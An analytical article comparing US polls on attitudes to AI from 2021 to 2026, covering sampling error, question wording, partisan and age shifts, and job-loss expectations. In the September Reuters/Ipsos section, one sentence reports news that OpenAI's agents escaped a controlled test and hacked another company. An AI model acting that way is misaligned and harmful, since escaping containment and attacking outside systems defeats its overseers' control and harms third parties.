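The 2023 poll has a credibility interval of 1.8 points, and the 2025 poll has a margin of error of 1.5 points. A fall of 3 points is just outside the combined range. But Ipsos publishes whole percentages, so the unrounded fall could be just over 2 points, which is inside the range.

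The test also assumes that Ipsos asked the same question of the same kind of sample. The wording was almost identical, but Ipsos (2023) interviewed volunteers and the 2025 poll used a random sample. That change could easily move a result by 3 points in either direction.

In 2025, 22% chose "don't know" or skipped the question, up from 17% who were unsure in 2023. Among people who gave an opinion, 73% agreed in 2023 (61 out of 83) and 74% agreed in 2025. The apparent fall in agreement therefore comes from more people giving no opinion, perhaps because survey volunteers are more willing to give one.

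The gap between the parties changed more. In 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw AI as a risk to humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In 2025, the figures were 58% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats. Past voters and current party supporters are not the same groups, but a swing from a 10-point gap to a 7-point gap in the opposite direction is too big to be due to chance. Trump's return to the White House may have reassured some Republicans, though neither poll tested that.

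### The Reuters/Ipsos polls of 2026

In June 2026, 73% of 4,531 adults told Ipsos they were worried about increased use of AI. Reuters called this slightly higher than the 68% in its 2023 poll. The margin of error for the difference is about 2.7 points, so the 5-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But this comparison also relies on the 2023 volunteer sample, and the questions may have been worded differently. Reuters described the 2023 result as concern about the "negative effects" of AI rather than its increased use.

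In the same June poll, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, 37% did not worry about this at all, and 10% were unsure or gave no answer. The 53% is not comparable with the 71% of August 2025, because that question was about people in general. Worry about household jobs was similar across age groups, education levels, and men and women, but it was more common among Democrats (61%) than Republicans (47%).

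Data centers were also unpopular. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 44% opposed them, but Ipsos describes this group as "strongly" opposed in one place and "strongly or somewhat" opposed in another. The first fits better with other polls. An Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the US, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 65% opposed an AI data center in their own community and 24% supported one. Of those opposed, 72% cited electricity costs as one reason.

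In September, 39% of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) described this as the highest level since Ipsos began asking the question in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance. Even without weighting, Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 interviews in each month to distinguish a rise of that size from chance.

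The record high is also weak evidence of a trend. If Ipsos asked the question every month from March, September's reading was the seventh, and it would have had about a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even if opinion had not changed.

In the September poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Asked to choose, 73% said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to keep a lead over other countries. Unlike the August 2025 statements on regulation, this question included something the country might have to give up. Ipsos conducted the poll soon after news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Some of these opinions may therefore have been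 reactions to recent news.

Quinnipiac has asked the same question about AI regulation twice. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, only slightly more than sampling error can explain.

### Pew's series since 2021

Pew has the longest series of comparable results. In six surveys, it asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The percentages come from Pew Research Center (2026).

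| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Pew worded the question a little differently in 2021, when it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples of what they do. The results for 2021 and 2022 are nearly the same, so the new wording probably made little difference.

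Almost all of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 14-point rise is far too large to be chance, especially as Pew Research Center's 2023 survey had 11,201 respondents. Most of the rise came from the middle category, which shrank by 10 points.

Pew Research Center also found that the share of people who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in 2023 and 40% in 2024. Yet concern did not rise between 2023 and 2024, so greater awareness does not automatically bring more worry.

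Since 2023 the "more concerned" share has stayed between 50% and 52%. The margin of error was 1.6 points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2026, so the margin for the difference between those two surveys is about 2.4 points. None of the changes since 2023 is that large.

The total held steady while age groups moved in opposite directions. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell in every survey, from 59% to 47%. The share of this older group who were more excited barely changed (7% in 2023 and 8% in 2026), so most of those who left the "more concerned" category must have moved to the middle one. Age groups have wider margins of error than the full sample, but changes of 12 or 13 points are probably too large to be due to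 chance.

### Gallup's harm and good

Gallup and Bentley University run an annual survey that asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who chose more harm was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Even if each survey had only 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for a change between surveys would be about 4 or 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either the fall or the rise. One of the earlier surveys had 5,458 respondents, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report*.

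Pew and Gallup agree that opinion in 2026 was about as negative as in 2023, but only Gallup found a clear improvement in between. Quinnipiac's results look more like Gallup's. The share of its respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while Pew's measure rose by only 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026.

One likely reason is that Pew's question measures whether concern or excitement is stronger. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2025 and is now deeply alarmed gives the same answer in both years. Someone can also come to think that AI does as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited. Gallup would record that change, but Pew would not.

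Pew and Gallup do agree that worry grew among young adults. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew found that concern in the same age group rose in both 2025 and 2026.

### Why the percentages differ

The answer options affect the percentages more than the choice of pollster does. The table compares five questions from 2026 about AI as a whole.

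| Poll | Subject | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Harm or good | 39 | 9 | 52 (equal harm and good) |
| Pew Research Center, June | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52 | 9 | 37 (equally concerned and excited) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Impact on society | 39 | 11 | 50 (unsure or no answer) |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in daily life | 55 | 34 | 11 (no opinion) |
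| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57 | 42 | About 1 |

Across the polls, the positive share ranges from 9% to 42% and the negative share from 39% to 57%. Few people were positive in polls where many gave neither answer. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos question left almost nobody in the middle. Its negative share was 57%, 18 points above Gallup's, and its positive share was 42%, 33 points above Gallup's. If the two samples held the same opinions, about a third of Gallup's middle group would have said "bad" when pressed and about two-thirds "good".

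That calculation is rough because the questions and dates differed, but it suggests that leaving out the middle group can mislead. Among people who took a side, 81% were negative in Gallup's survey and 58% in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. Comparing only those two figures would make the polls seem to disagree widely, when they may hardly disagree at all.

The August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos questions about concern each named a danger, such as permanent job losses, and did not require respondents to weigh it against any benefit. In its August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, Pew asked both this kind of question and one that compared concern with excitement. It found that 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in general, while 86% were at least somewhat concerned about "AI leading to job loss" (56% extremely or very concerned, 30% somewhat). The same people answered both questions in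 the same week, so the 35-point gap must be due to the questions.

Pew's 86% is higher than the Reuters/Ipsos total of 71% on jobs, but worry didn't necessarily fall between 2024 and 2025. Pew's scale had three levels of concern above "not too concerned", while Ipsos' had two above "not very concerned". Pew's question also wasn't limited to permanent job losses.

### More Americans expect job losses

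On jobs, the three pollsters with repeated questions all found a rise.

| Pollster | Expectation | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 64 (August 2024) | 71 |
| Gallup | Fewer US jobs over the next 10 years | 73 (2025) | 79 |
| Quinnipiac | Fewer job opportunities for people | 56 (April 2025) | 70 |

Pew's 7-point rise is well outside the 2.4-point margin of error for the difference, and Pew used the same question and type of sample both times. Quinnipiac's 14-point rise also exceeds its margin of about 4 points. Gallup's figure had been 75% before 2025, so part of its 6-point rise reversed a small dip. Pew's 71% for 2026 happens to equal the Reuters/Ipsos figure for August 2025, but Pew measured a prediction while Ipsos measured concern.

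Gallup's share is higher than Pew's even though its question covers a shorter period. Much of the difference is probably because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 14% chose. Without those respondents and the 1% who gave no answer, Pew's figure would be about 83%.

Expectations worsened before any general loss of jobs. In June 2026 Reuters noted that the US economy had posted strong job gains in recent months, although some companies, such as the software firm Intuit, had announced AI-related cuts. People may have been reacting to those announcements, to predictions in the news or to what they saw AI do. These polls cannot separate these causes.

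### What AI experts expected

Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. Of these, 39% expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. Experts were more likely than the public to think it would not make much difference (33% to 14%) or would lead to more jobs (19% to 5%). Fewer experts (25%) than members of the public (56%) were extremely or very concerned about job loss.

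Yet experts were as pessimistic as the public, or more so, about some occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and the two groups gave nearly equal responses for journalists and software engineers. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. Experts also saw more risk than the public did for lawyers, and less for teachers and doctors. Much of the disagreement over the total number of jobs may therefore be about whether AI will create enough new work to replace what it removes.

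Pew collected these answers in 2024, so they are weak evidence of what experts think now. The public's expectations have worsened since then, and experts may have changed their minds too, as AI systems have become far more capable.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

People who expect AI to reduce employment often don't fear for their own jobs. In April 2025, 56% of 1,562 adults told Quinnipiac University that AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. Among the 867 respondents with jobs, 21% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, including 6% who were very concerned. Another 56% were not concerned at all.

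Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, called this a "Workforce Paradox", but people can reasonably expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without expecting to lose their own. If AI removed one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who expected to keep theirs. There is a paradox only if people underestimate their own risk, which pollsters cannot measure without knowing what will happen to those people. A worker who fears that AI will lower their pay or reduce openings elsewhere could also answer "not concerned" about their job becoming obsolete.

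Personal worry has begun to rise as well. In April 2025 it was essentially unchanged from Quinnipiac's May 2023 poll, but by March 2026 it had risen 9 points to 30%. That is more than the margin of error for the difference, about 5 or 6 points for samples of this size. Expectations of job losses in general rose faster, so the gap between the two widened from 35 to 40 points.

The 53% in the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll is much higher than Quinnipiac's 30%, mainly because the questions covered different people. Quinnipiac asked workers about their own jobs. Reuters/Ipsos respondents, including retired people, could also have had a spouse, an adult child or a housemate in mind.
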